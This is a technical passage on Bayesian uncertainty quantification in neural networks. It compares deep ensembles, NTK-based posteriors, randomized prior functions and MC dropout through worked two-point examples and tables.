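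The observed outputs y do not appear in V(x), just as they do not appear in the variance of a GP with fixed kernel settings. Random network distillation trains a network to imitate another network with fixed random weights, using only the training inputs, and treats the remaining error as a measure of novelty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the infinite-width limit, half the average squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. In that limit, one can therefore compute the ensemble's variance without the observed outputs.

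The same work gives the distribution of the variance estimated from a small ensemble. For five wide networks, the default size, the estimate is the true variance times a chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom, divided by four. The estimated standard deviation therefore lies between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one in 95% of cases, so the ensemble can easily rank the uncertainty of two queries in the wrong order by chance. With 50 networks the range narrows to 0.80 to 1.20. These figures assume the sum of squared deviations is divided by M − 1, where M is the number of networks. The mixture formula divides by M, which makes the variance from five networks 20% too low on average.

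At finite width the observed outputs do matter, because the NTK varies from one random start to the next. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the variance into parts. One comes from the starting functions and approaches V(x) as the network widens. The others involve the random variation in the kernel and shrink in proportion to one over the width. Doubling all the outputs y would quadruple the part that comes only from the kernel. In a small example with two-dimensional inputs, the part from the starting functions grew with distance from the data, while the kernel-related part varied with the angle between the query and the data. Two inputs in the same direction from the origin could therefore have similar kernel-related variance but very different variance from the starting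 functions.

### The two-point example

The running example has outputs of 1 at x = −1 and x = +1. Suppose the NTK is a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. At x = 0, both coefficients a(x) are 0.534. At x = 3, they are 0.138 for the nearer observation and −0.018 for the farther one. The average prediction is therefore 1.07 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 3, the same as for the GP with this kernel.

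The spread depends on the starting functions. Suppose these are straight lines b + cx, where b and c are independent with mean zero and variance 1. At x = 0 the slope cancels, because its effects at the two observations are equal and opposite. What remains of the starting function is

b − 0.534 × 2b = −0.07b

so the spread is 0.07. At x = 3 the remainder is 0.88b + 2.84c, and the spread is 2.98. Other starting functions leave other remainders:

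| Starting functions | Spread at x = 0 (gap) | Spread at x = 3 (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the same kernel as the NTK, with standard deviation s | 0.59s | 0.99s |
| Straight lines with random offset and slope | 0.07 | 2.98 |
| Random constants with variance 1 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| The same function for every network | 0 | 0 |

All four ensembles have the same data, the same NTK and the same average prediction. In the first row, with s = 1, the spreads equal those of the GP. The straight lines make the ensemble eight times more certain in the gap and three times less certain at x = 3. Two exact observations determine a straight line, so a Bayesian who considered only straight lines would have no uncertainty at any input, which means that the straight-line ensemble doesn't give that posterior either.

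Because of the factor s, starting weights that make the initial outputs twice as large double the spread everywhere, whatever the training data. Expressing the outputs in units twice as large also doubles the spread relative to those outputs.

### Is the spread a Bayesian posterior?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one candidate function is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it, whereas an ensemble combines models into something more powerful than any of them. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) replied that some ensembles work this way but deep ensembles do not. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and are each trained to fit all of the data, so with enough data they converge on one function, as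 a posterior does.

They argue that an accurate average over the posterior does not require faithful samples from it. If two weight settings produce nearly the same function, the second adds little to the average, and a method that explores around one peak of the posterior collects many such duplicates. Separately trained networks usually end at different peaks and represent more distinct functions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) formally describes this as approximating the posterior with an equally weighted mixture of point masses, each at a local peak.

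Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a regression problem with one input and several clusters of data, using 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. Between the clusters, the predictions of an ensemble of 50 networks had a spread similar to the reference. Variational inference, which fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight around one peak of the posterior, was extremely overconfident there. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, while drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly helped.

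*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses the covariance formula to argue the opposite. In a wide nonlinear network, the starting kernel and the NTK are not proportional, so a standard ensemble does not sample from a posterior. Adding more networks brings the spread closer to V(x), which is not a posterior variance.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, as the running example shows for a real architecture. Take a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units, standard Gaussian starting weights and hidden offsets, and an output scaled by √(2/n). Let φ be the angle between the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1). As n goes to infinity the two kernels are

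κ(x, x′) = √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²)) × (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π

Θ(x, x′) = κ(x, x′) + (1 + xx′)(π − φ) / π

Inserting these into the formulas above gives:

| | Spread at x = 0 | Spread at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting functions, before training | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Exact posterior with κ as the prior kernel | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Standard deep ensemble | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| Exact posterior with the NTK as the prior kernel | 0.76 | 2.38 |

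The second row gives the exact posterior for a wide Bayesian neural network whose prior is the distribution of the starting weights. The ensemble's spread is within 3% of that posterior's spread at both queries, which agrees with what Wilson and Izmailov saw. But the ensemble's spread is only about half that in the last row, which gives the posterior that He and colleagues consider the natural counterpart of training all layers.

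The order of the rows holds generally. He and colleagues prove that, for noise-free data and infinite width, the ensemble's variance is never below the posterior variance for κ and never above the posterior variance for the NTK. The lower bound holds because the posterior for κ predicts f₀(x) from f₀(X) with the coefficients that leave the smallest possible variance. Training applies the NTK's coefficients instead, which cannot leave a smaller variance.

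(The straight lines in the previous example break the upper bound, because their variance at x = 3 is larger than the illustrative NTK's. In a real network the NTK always contains the starting kernel as one of its parts.)

A deep ensemble can therefore be close to a Bayesian posterior without being one, but this closeness does not guarantee that its uncertainty is well calibrated. Both posteriors in the table are exact, yet one has twice the spread of the other, and which one is better calibrated depends on the function being learned.

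Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further than Wilson and Izmailov and argue that deep ensembles are exactly Bayesian, with a prior learned from the data. That prior is a mixture of single points in weight space. Their argument makes the label "Bayesian" accurate but removes most of its usual meaning, because the prior gives zero probability to every function except those of a few trained networks. It therefore offers no independent reason to believe that the networks' disagreement in a gap in the training data has the right size.

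### Disagreement as the effect of added capacity

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) interpret the spread in a way unrelated to missing data. They study random-feature models, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. Such a model draws D random functions of the input, called features, and keeps them fixed. A typical feature is one ReLU unit with random weights. Training adjusts only the coefficients in a weighted sum of the features, like training only the last layer of a network. With more features than data points, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest norm.

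Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own D features, equals a single model with infinitely many features. An ensemble's variance is the expected squared distance between one member and the average, so here it is the expected squared distance between a model with D features and the model with infinitely many. A large variance at x means that the prediction there would probably change if the model had more features.

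Whether the spread also reflects uncertainty in the usual sense depends on the distribution of the features. Most earlier analyses treated them as Gaussian, and in that case the variance is

V(x) = r²(x) × yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1)

where N is the number of observations, K is the matrix of kernel values that the features imply and r²(x) is the GP posterior variance for that kernel. Only r²(x) depends on the query, so the ensemble ranks queries exactly as the GP does. The size of the spread is another matter. In the two-point example with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, an ensemble with D = 203 has a spread of 0.056 at x = 0 and 0.093 at x = 3. With D = 803 both values halve, although the data are the same. With infinitely many features the spread is zero everywhere, and the two observations still reveal no more about the function at x = 3 than they did before.

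Without the Gaussian assumption, the ensemble can even rank queries by uncertainty in a different order from the GP. The GP derivation split an unknown value into a part that depends on the values at the training inputs and an independent remainder. The same split works for each Gaussian feature, and the remainder has the same variance whatever the feature's values at the training inputs. For a ReLU feature, the remainder depends on those values. If the feature is positive at both x = −1 and x = +1, it is linear between them, so its value at x = 0 is exactly the average of the two and there is no remainder. If it is positive at one and zero at the other, it bends somewhere in between, and its value at x = 0 is uncertain because the two values don't determine where. The second factor in the variance then changes with the query, so the ensemble's spread is no longer a constant multiple of the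 GP's.

In an experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU features per model, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially across the input range. They conclude that the variance of such an ensemble generally has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation, and advise caution in safety-critical uses.

Not all of this carries over to trained neural networks. The random-feature models start with all coefficients at zero, so their starting function adds nothing to the spread. All of their spread comes from random variation in the features, which corresponds to the kernel-related part that Kobayashi and colleagues isolated. An ordinary network starts from a random function, and some of that function remains after training at any width. The deep ensemble in the ReLU table above still has a spread of 1.27 at x = 3 with infinitely many units, so widening the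 networks does not by itself remove the disagreement. The average of that ensemble is a(x)ᵀy, which is the prediction of an infinitely wide network that starts from the zero function. The ensemble's spread therefore measures how far its members' predictions typically are from that network's prediction, and most of this distance is due to the random start.

The result about averages has more support. Dern and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles made predictions close to those of a single large network, and had about the same error as a single network with the same total number of parameters. The paper also cites earlier work on image classifiers in which ensemble variance correlated strongly with the improvement from using a larger model. These findings suggest that capacity accounts for part of the disagreement in practice, so the members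 of an ensemble of very large models may hardly disagree at all.

### Repairs: adding the missing randomness

Several methods change the training so that each network becomes a sample from a posterior. A model with a single unknown number θ shows the principle. Let the prior for θ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let one observation y have noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Ordinary training with a penalty on θ² gives y/2 every time, with no spread. Now draw a random value θ̃ from the prior, add fresh noise to the observation to get ỹ, and minimise

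(ỹ − θ)² + (θ̃ − θ)²

The solution is (ỹ + θ̃)/2. Over repeated draws, its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, both matching the posterior. Leaving out either source of randomness halves the variance.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that this works for every linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. The paper deals with agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has never received a reward, the networks in its ensemble may all learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never tried. To prevent this, each network is paired with a second network, called its prior function, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. These sums agree on the training data because each trainable network learns to compensate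 for its prior function there, but they differ elsewhere because the compensation is incomplete.

Anchored ensembles, the method of *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), apply the same idea to the weights. Each network's loss penalises the distance between its weights and its own anchor, a set of weights drawn from the prior. According to *Which Model to Trust* (2021), the method samples from the true posterior under two conditions that neural networks meet only in part. Osband and colleagues found that prior functions did significantly better than anchoring the weights in reinforcement learning.

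For wide networks, adding a prior function with the same architecture as the trainable network changes the initial kernel from κ to 2κ and leaves the NTK unchanged. By the covariance formula, this doubles the variance at every input when the data are noise-free and training uses no penalty. In the ReLU example, the spreads rise from 0.37 and 1.27 to 0.52 and 1.80. Because the spread grows by the same factor everywhere, the ensemble's ranking of inputs by uncertainty does not change. The mismatch between the initial kernel and the NTK also remains.

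He and colleagues remove the mismatch itself. The NTK is a sum of contributions from all the layers, and the contribution of the last layer is exactly the starting kernel κ. A standard network therefore starts with too little randomness, because its starting function lacks the variance Θ − κ that belongs to the earlier layers. They supply it by adding a fixed function

δ(x) = g(x)·θ*

where g(x) is the gradient at the starting weights and θ* is a second random draw of the weights with the last layer set to zero. The starting kernel of the sum is κ + (Θ − κ) = Θ. Each trained network is then an exact sample from the posterior with the NTK as the prior kernel, in the limit of infinite width. In the ReLU example the spreads become 0.76 and 2.38. The change adds little computation.

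The larger spread helps only where a standard ensemble is overconfident. He and colleagues trained networks on the first 700,000 records of a chronological dataset of 2008 flight delays and tested them on later blocks of 100,000. On the block immediately after the training data, the modified ensembles had a slightly worse NLL than standard ones. On later blocks, where conditions had changed more, the modified ensembles generally did better. He and colleagues say there is no general rule for predicting when the extra caution will help, because real models are always misspecified.

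Noisy data also require adding noise to the outputs and penalizing distance from the starting weights, a step He and colleagues took from Osband's work. They assumed that a wide network still behaves linearly under this penalty, which Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues have since proved. With a penalty of strength β, a wide network converges to the GP posterior mean for noise of variance β, again with its own starting function as the prior mean. The penalty alone does not make the spread of an ensemble a posterior spread. In the one-number example, using only the penalty corresponds to leaving out the noise on y, which gives a variance of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also propose a shifted network, which replaces the random starting function with a prior mean the modeller chooses. One such network gives the posterior mean directly, but an ensemble of them would have no spread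 because the random start no longer affects the result.

These results apply to networks whose kernel stays fixed, but the NTK of a practical network adapts to the data during training. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the adapted kernel. They train one network and replace it with its linear approximation around the final weights. They then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to those weights many times and retrain the linear model from each perturbed start. Before retraining, the perturbed functions differ from the trained network by g(x)·z, where z is the noise, so their kernel is γ²g(x)·g(x′), or γ² times the trained network's NTK. This proportionality, which a standard ensemble lacks, holds by construction at any width. For squared error, the retrained models are samples from a GP posterior.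 In their experiments the method matched or outperformed leading alternatives and needed less computation than a deep ensemble. The spread of its predictions is proportional to γ, so the modeller still has to decide how large the uncertainty should be.

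## MC dropout: uncertainty from switching units off

MC dropout gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off different units each time, so it needs only one training run, while a deep ensemble of five networks needs five. Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data. It sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so that no unit can rely on any other being present. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on when making predictions, and argued that the varied predictions approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior.

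### The procedure

The modeller first chooses a dropout rate p, the probability of switching off a unit. The method then has four steps:

1. During training, draw a new random mask for every example. The mask sets each unit's output to zero with probability p. Divide the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − p, which keeps the average output unchanged.
2. Minimise the squared error under these masks, usually with a penalty on the squared weights.
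3. At a query x, run the trained network T times, each time with a new mask.
4. Take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the spread. For the total variance, add a noise variance 1/τ.

The number τ is the precision, and in the original method it is the same at every input. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

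### The variational argument

Variational inference replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximation q, it is the average of log(q/posterior) over weights drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. By Bayes' rule, minimising it is the same as minimising

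−(average over q of log p(D | θ)) + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani take q to be the distribution over weights that dropout implies. Each unit switches off independently with probability p, which sets all the weights leading out of it to zero. Otherwise those weights equal their trained values m, which include the factor 1/(1 − p) from the first step. Training adjusts only m.

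Two approximations then lead to ordinary dropout training. With Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, the log-likelihood is −τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. A single random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of its average over q. For a Gaussian prior with variance s² on each weight, the KL term is approximately (1 − p)‖m‖²/(2s²), plus terms that do not depend on m. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of examples, gives

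(1/2N) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² + (1 − p)‖m‖² / (2τNs²)

where ŷ_i is the output under the mask drawn for example i. This is the usual dropout loss with a weight penalty. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and such a penalty has therefore, on this argument, already fitted an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani identify the posterior as that of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of GPs in which each takes the output of the one before as its input.

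The approximation of the KL term is the weaker of the two. A distribution concentrated on isolated points has an infinite KL divergence from any Gaussian. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ, but the divergence still grows without limit as σ approaches zero. They fix σ near a computer's rounding error, 10⁻³³ in their example, and drop the large constant that results. The constant does not affect the best m, but it causes trouble when a modeller uses the same objective to choose the scale of the prior, as *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, acknowledges.

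### The variance for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, and drop only the hidden units. Let h_k(x) be the output of unit k and v_k its output weight. One pass gives

f(x) = Σ z_k v_k h_k(x) / (1 − p)

where z_k is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. Write c_k(x) = v_k h_k(x) for the average contribution of unit k. Since z_k has variance p(1 − p), the k-th term has variance p(1 − p)c_k(x)²/(1 − p)². The units switch off independently, so their variances add:

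Var f(x) = p/(1 − p) × Σ c_k(x)²

The formula does not contain the distance from x to the training inputs, so the data affect the spread only through the trained weights. Large contributions from individual units produce a large spread even if they cancel in the prediction. With p = 0.1, two units that contribute 5 and −5 give an average prediction of 0 and a spread of 2.4. For ReLU units, the variance is a convex function of x, so it cannot rise to a peak inside a gap in the training inputs.

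### The two-point example

The running example has outputs of 1 at x = −1 and x = +1. Take two fixed hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with p = 0.1, no weight penalty and no output offset. Only the first unit is active at x = 1. With probability 0.9 it survives and the network returns v/0.9. With probability 0.1 the network returns 0. The expected squared error is

0.9 × (1 − v/0.9)² + 0.1

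which is lowest at v = 0.9. The second unit has the same weight by symmetry. At both observations the average prediction is 0.9, and the spread is √(0.1/0.9) × 0.9 = 0.3. At x = 3 the contribution is 2.7 and the spread is 0.9. At x = 0 both units return zero whatever the mask, so the spread is 0.

The network can produce only four functions:

| Units switched on | Probability | Function | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 3 |
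|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | \|x\| | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First only | 0.09 | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second only | 0.09 | max(0, −x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the candidate functions that dropout produces, only |x| passes through both observations. In the noise-free Gaussian process and the deep ensemble, every candidate function did, so those methods had no spread at the observations. At x = 0, halfway between the observations, the spread was 0.59 for the GP with a length scale of 1 and 0.37 for the wide ReLU ensemble. Dropout instead has some uncertainty at the observations and none at x = 0.

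Using a small number of passes adds sampling error to the estimated spread. With T = 10, the first unit stays on in all ten passes with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the estimated spread at x = 1 would be exactly zero about a third of the time. The sampling error is less extreme in larger networks, because the output depends on many units.

### More data, the same spread

In a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ian Osband objected that dropout measures risk, the scatter of outcomes, rather than uncertainty about the function. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) summarises the complaint as saying that the uncertainty does not decrease as more data arrive. Osband and colleagues later stated it as a lemma. If a network minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty, repeating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution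 unchanged, because repetition does not alter an average. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, since new data are rarely exact copies of old data, but a posterior must respond to repeated independent measurements.

The lemma does not quite cover the loss derived above, whose penalty shrinks as N grows. The two-point example shows what happens in that case. Suppose the modeller assumes noise of variance 1, so that repeated measurements are informative, and gives each output weight a prior variance of 1. After n copies of the dataset, the exact posterior variance of each weight is 1/(n + 1). Dropout with the variational penalty gives m = n/(n + 1) and a spread of 0.3m at x = 1:

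| Copies of the dataset | Exact posterior spread at x = 1 | Dropout, no penalty | Dropout, variational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, the spread stays at 0.30 as data are added and matches the posterior only at ten copies, by coincidence. With the variational penalty, the spread grows with more data when it should shrink, because more data weaken the penalty and allow larger weights, which increase the spread at a fixed dropout rate.

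### What the spread depends on

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's calculation and extended it. They study K identical units whose sum has to match observations with average ȳ. Training under dropout gives

Var f = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

The formula for the variance includes neither the number of observations nor their scatter, so "risk" is not an accurate name for the dropout spread either. Like noise, the spread does not shrink with more data, but it does not follow the actual noise. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 units and 3,200 observations around an average of 10, using one dataset with little scatter and another with much more. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050 for both. The measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076, a difference they attribute to sampling. At a rate of 0.5, the theoretical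 variance was roughly four times as large, at 0.199, and the measured variances were 0.214 and 0.249.

The number of units does appear in the formula. If each hidden unit in the two-point example is split into 100 copies, each with its own weight and its own chance of switching off, the data and the functions the network can represent stay the same. But each copy contributes only about 0.01 at x = 1, so the sum of squares falls from 0.81 to about 0.01. The spread drops from 0.3 to 0.033 at the observations and from 0.9 to 0.10 at x = 3. A Bayesian, by contrast, could split the units in the same way, give each copy a hundredth of the prior variance, and get the same posterior as before. Restoring the spread of 0.3 at the observations would take a dropout rate above 0.9, and in an experiment in *Deep Insights*, a network with a rate of 0.9 did not converge.

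The spread is also proportional to the size of the output. If both observations were 101 instead of 1, the spread at x = 1 would be 30.3, although we would learn nothing new about the function's shape from adding 100 to every output. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same pattern in nonlinear networks trained on noise-free curves, with larger uncertainty where the curve was higher. They suggest that applying dropout only to the inner layers could help when outputs vary widely.

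These results are for networks without an output offset, and adding one can eliminate the spread. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network with an offset on noisy data around a constant 0.5, training drove all the weights to zero and the offset to the constant, leaving no spread. In the two-point example, the best network with an offset likewise predicts 1 everywhere with no spread, including at x = 3. Most users would leave the offset at its default setting, even though it determines whether the spread at x = 3 is 0.9 or zero.

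One result from Gal and Ghahramani seems to contradict the dependence on the dropout rate. They trained networks with smooth (tanh) units on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, using dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainties differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. A deep network can partly offset a higher rate by spreading its prediction over more units, which the network in the two-unit example cannot do. This might reconcile the findings, but the result comes from a single dataset of about 200 points.

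### Is MC dropout Bayesian?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. They built a true function from ten bumps with random Gaussian heights, then fitted a model with the same ten bumps to noisy observations. The exact posterior for this model is Gaussian. Dropout can switch the ten heights on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so it spreads its probability over 1,024 functions. None of these was the true function, which therefore had probability zero. Approximations with a Gaussian distribution over the heights all gave the true function a positive density.

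Giving the true function zero probability does not by itself make dropout's uncertainty estimates poor. A deep ensemble of five networks represents only five functions, yet its spread can still be close to that of an exact posterior. A dropout network with hundreds of units has too many possible masks to enumerate.

Le Folgoc and colleagues have a better argument, based on where the candidates lie. Dropout makes all 1,024 by setting some of the heights in one trained set to zero. It therefore produces many separate peaks even when the posterior has only one, and the positions of those peaks give no information about which other functions would fit the data.

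They also interpret dropout as starting from a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has an on/off variable and the dropout rate is part of the prior. Bayesian inference would update the probabilities of the on/off variables after seeing the data. Dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the on/off variables from the prior. In the two-point example without noise, updating would rule out every mask except the one with both units on, because the others miss an observation. Dropout still uses them in 19% of its passes. No amount of data changes the probability of a mask, which also explains the behaviour under repeated data.

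The variational argument is consistent with this criticism, since it only requires q to be the best member of its family, however poor the family is. But that gives no reason to expect q to have the right spread. With a fixed dropout rate, the family contains no narrow distribution around a good fit.

### Tuning the dropout rate

One reply is that the dropout rate and the precision τ are settings to tune, like the length scale of a GP. Gal and Ghahramani chose τ by its log-likelihood on held-out data, with dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. MC dropout had a better test log-likelihood than two earlier approximations to Bayesian neural networks on each of ten regression datasets. Training for ten times as long improved the results considerably. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) tuned the dropout rate together with the precision and trained its networks to convergence.

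Tuning can correct the overall size of the uncertainty on data like the held-out data, but it has much less control over how the spread varies between inputs. In the two-point example the spread is √(p(1 − p)) × |x|, so at every dropout rate it is three times as large at x = 3 as at x = 1, and zero at x = 0. Raising the noise variance 1/τ widens the intervals, but it adds the same variance at every input, familiar or not. If the held-out points also lie at x = −1 and x = +1 and have outputs of 1, the best dropout rate is zero. The network then predicts 3 at x = 3 with no model uncertainty, even if the true function is x² and the correct value is 9.

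Searching over rates also takes many training runs, and a single search is not enough if data keep arriving. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rate something the network learns. They accept the core of the criticism: at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which spoils the fit. For a layer with K units they restore a part of the KL term that does not matter when p is fixed:

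−K × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the on/off choice and is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the dropout rate towards one half, more strongly in larger layers. The data pull the rate towards zero, more strongly when there are more data points.

Gradient descent cannot adjust p through masks that jump between 0 and 1. Concrete Dropout therefore replaces the on/off choice with a continuous variable,

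z̃ = sigmoid([log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t)

where u is uniform between 0 and 1 and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Each unit's output is multiplied by 1 − z̃. When the temperature t is small, z̃ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with p.

In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates started near 0.5 with ten observations and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The model uncertainty also fell, while the estimated noise approached its true value. This fixes the most basic fault that Osband identified, but it does not ensure that the model uncertainty falls at the right speed. Osband and colleagues point out that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

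The two-unit example shows how large that error can be. With noise and prior variances of 1 and n copies of the dataset, the objective in *Deep Insights* has its minimum where p/(1 − p) = exp(−n²/(2n + 2)):

| Copies of the dataset | Learned dropout rate | Spread at x = 1 | Exact posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.10 |

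The learned spread is too small even at small n, and it shrinks almost to zero as n grows, because the odds of dropping a unit fall exponentially with n while the exact spread falls only as 1/√n. The decline is slower in large layers, where each unit matters less and the entropy term has more weight. At x = 0, the spread is zero at every dropout rate.

Concrete Dropout had a better test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four of nine regression datasets and a worse one on the other five. Gal and colleagues still set the prior's length scale by hand for each dataset. *Deep Insights* shows that the objective is not always a reliable guide to test performance. With the noise precision set to 20 or 50, dropout rates that scored well on the objective also predicted test data well. At a precision of 10, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout but had a worse test log-likelihood.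 With a thousand times as much data, the objective and the test log-likelihood agreed again.

### Cost

The most practical argument for MC dropout is its efficiency. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a computationally efficient alternative to a traditional Bayesian neural network. It adds no weights, and an engineer can apply it to a network already trained with dropout without retraining. The forward passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass.

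MC dropout saves computation mainly in training. At prediction time, ten passes take twice as much computation as an ensemble of five networks of the same size, and 1,000 passes take 200 times as much. Tuning reduces the advantage further. On one of Gal and Ghahramani's datasets, training with known settings took 95 seconds, but searching for those settings as well brought the total to 276 seconds. For large vision models that train for days, Gal and colleagues estimate that learning the dropout rates can save weeks of such searching.

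## Gaps between regions of data

The spread of a model's predictions should rise from each edge of a gap and peak somewhere in between. Deep ensembles and Gaussian processes with common kernels usually behave this way. MC dropout often doesn't, and it can't behave this way with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

In the running example, the gap becomes narrower or wider if the two observations, both with an output of 1, move closer together or farther apart. The spread halfway between them is then:

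| Distance between the observations | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP, squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Deep ensemble of very wide ReLU networks | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MC dropout, two-unit network with p = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the observations, the dropout network's spread stays at 0.3, whatever the distance.

### What one hidden layer cannot represent

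Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the variance of MC dropout is a convex function of the input. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, and it holds for any weights, dropout rate, prior or training procedure. On the line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values, so if the variance is 0.1 at two points on opposite edges of a gap, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them.

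The proof starts from the dropout variance formula for one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are fixed and the units' variances add. With w_k as the random output weight of unit k, b as the output offset and a_k(x) as the sum that enters the unit, which is a linear function of x, the formula is

Var f(x) = Σ Var(w_k) max(0, a_k(x))² + Var(b)

The graph of max(0, a_k(x))² is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so the function is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex.

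A related bound applies to Bayesian neural networks that approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, known as the mean-field approximation. For a point r on the line segment between p and q,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the spread is 0.1 at both ends of a line segment, the spread at a point r on the segment is at most 0.14. This bound holds only in two cases. In the first, the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than either end is. In the second, the segment runs parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and r is closer to that plane than either end is.

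The first-layer weights now vary too, which adds the term Σ (mean of w_k)² Var(max(0, a_k(x))). The variance of a single unit need not be convex. But with one input, if the unit's average slope is positive, its variance increases to the right of the origin and is at least as large at x as at −x, so its variance at r cannot exceed its variance at the right-hand end. The same limit holds at the left-hand end for units with a negative average slope, and adding the two limits gives the bound. The argument depends on the origin, so it does not cover a gap from x = 4 to x = 6, but modellers usually centre their inputs, which tends to put the origin in the middle of the data.

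To test both results, Foong, Burt and colleagues trained networks of 50 units to match a target variance that peaked in a gap, without also fitting data. Both kinds of network gave too little variance near the middle and too much farther out.

### Why the weights must vary together

The variance formula has no covariance terms, because the output weights are independent. With such terms, the spread can vanish at the observations and remain large between them. Take the network

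f(x) = b + w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, −x)

and the three V-shaped candidates from the first section, 1, |x| and 2 − |x|. All three have w₁ = w₂ = w and b = 1 − w, with w equal to 0, 1 or −1. Whenever the slopes increase, the offset decreases by the same amount, so every candidate passes through both observations. Now suppose that b, w₁ and w₂ keep the same variances but vary independently:

| | Spread at x = 0 (gap) | Spread at x = ±1 (observations) |
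|---|---|---|
| Weights vary together | 0.82 | 0 |
| Weights vary independently | 0.82 | 1.15 |

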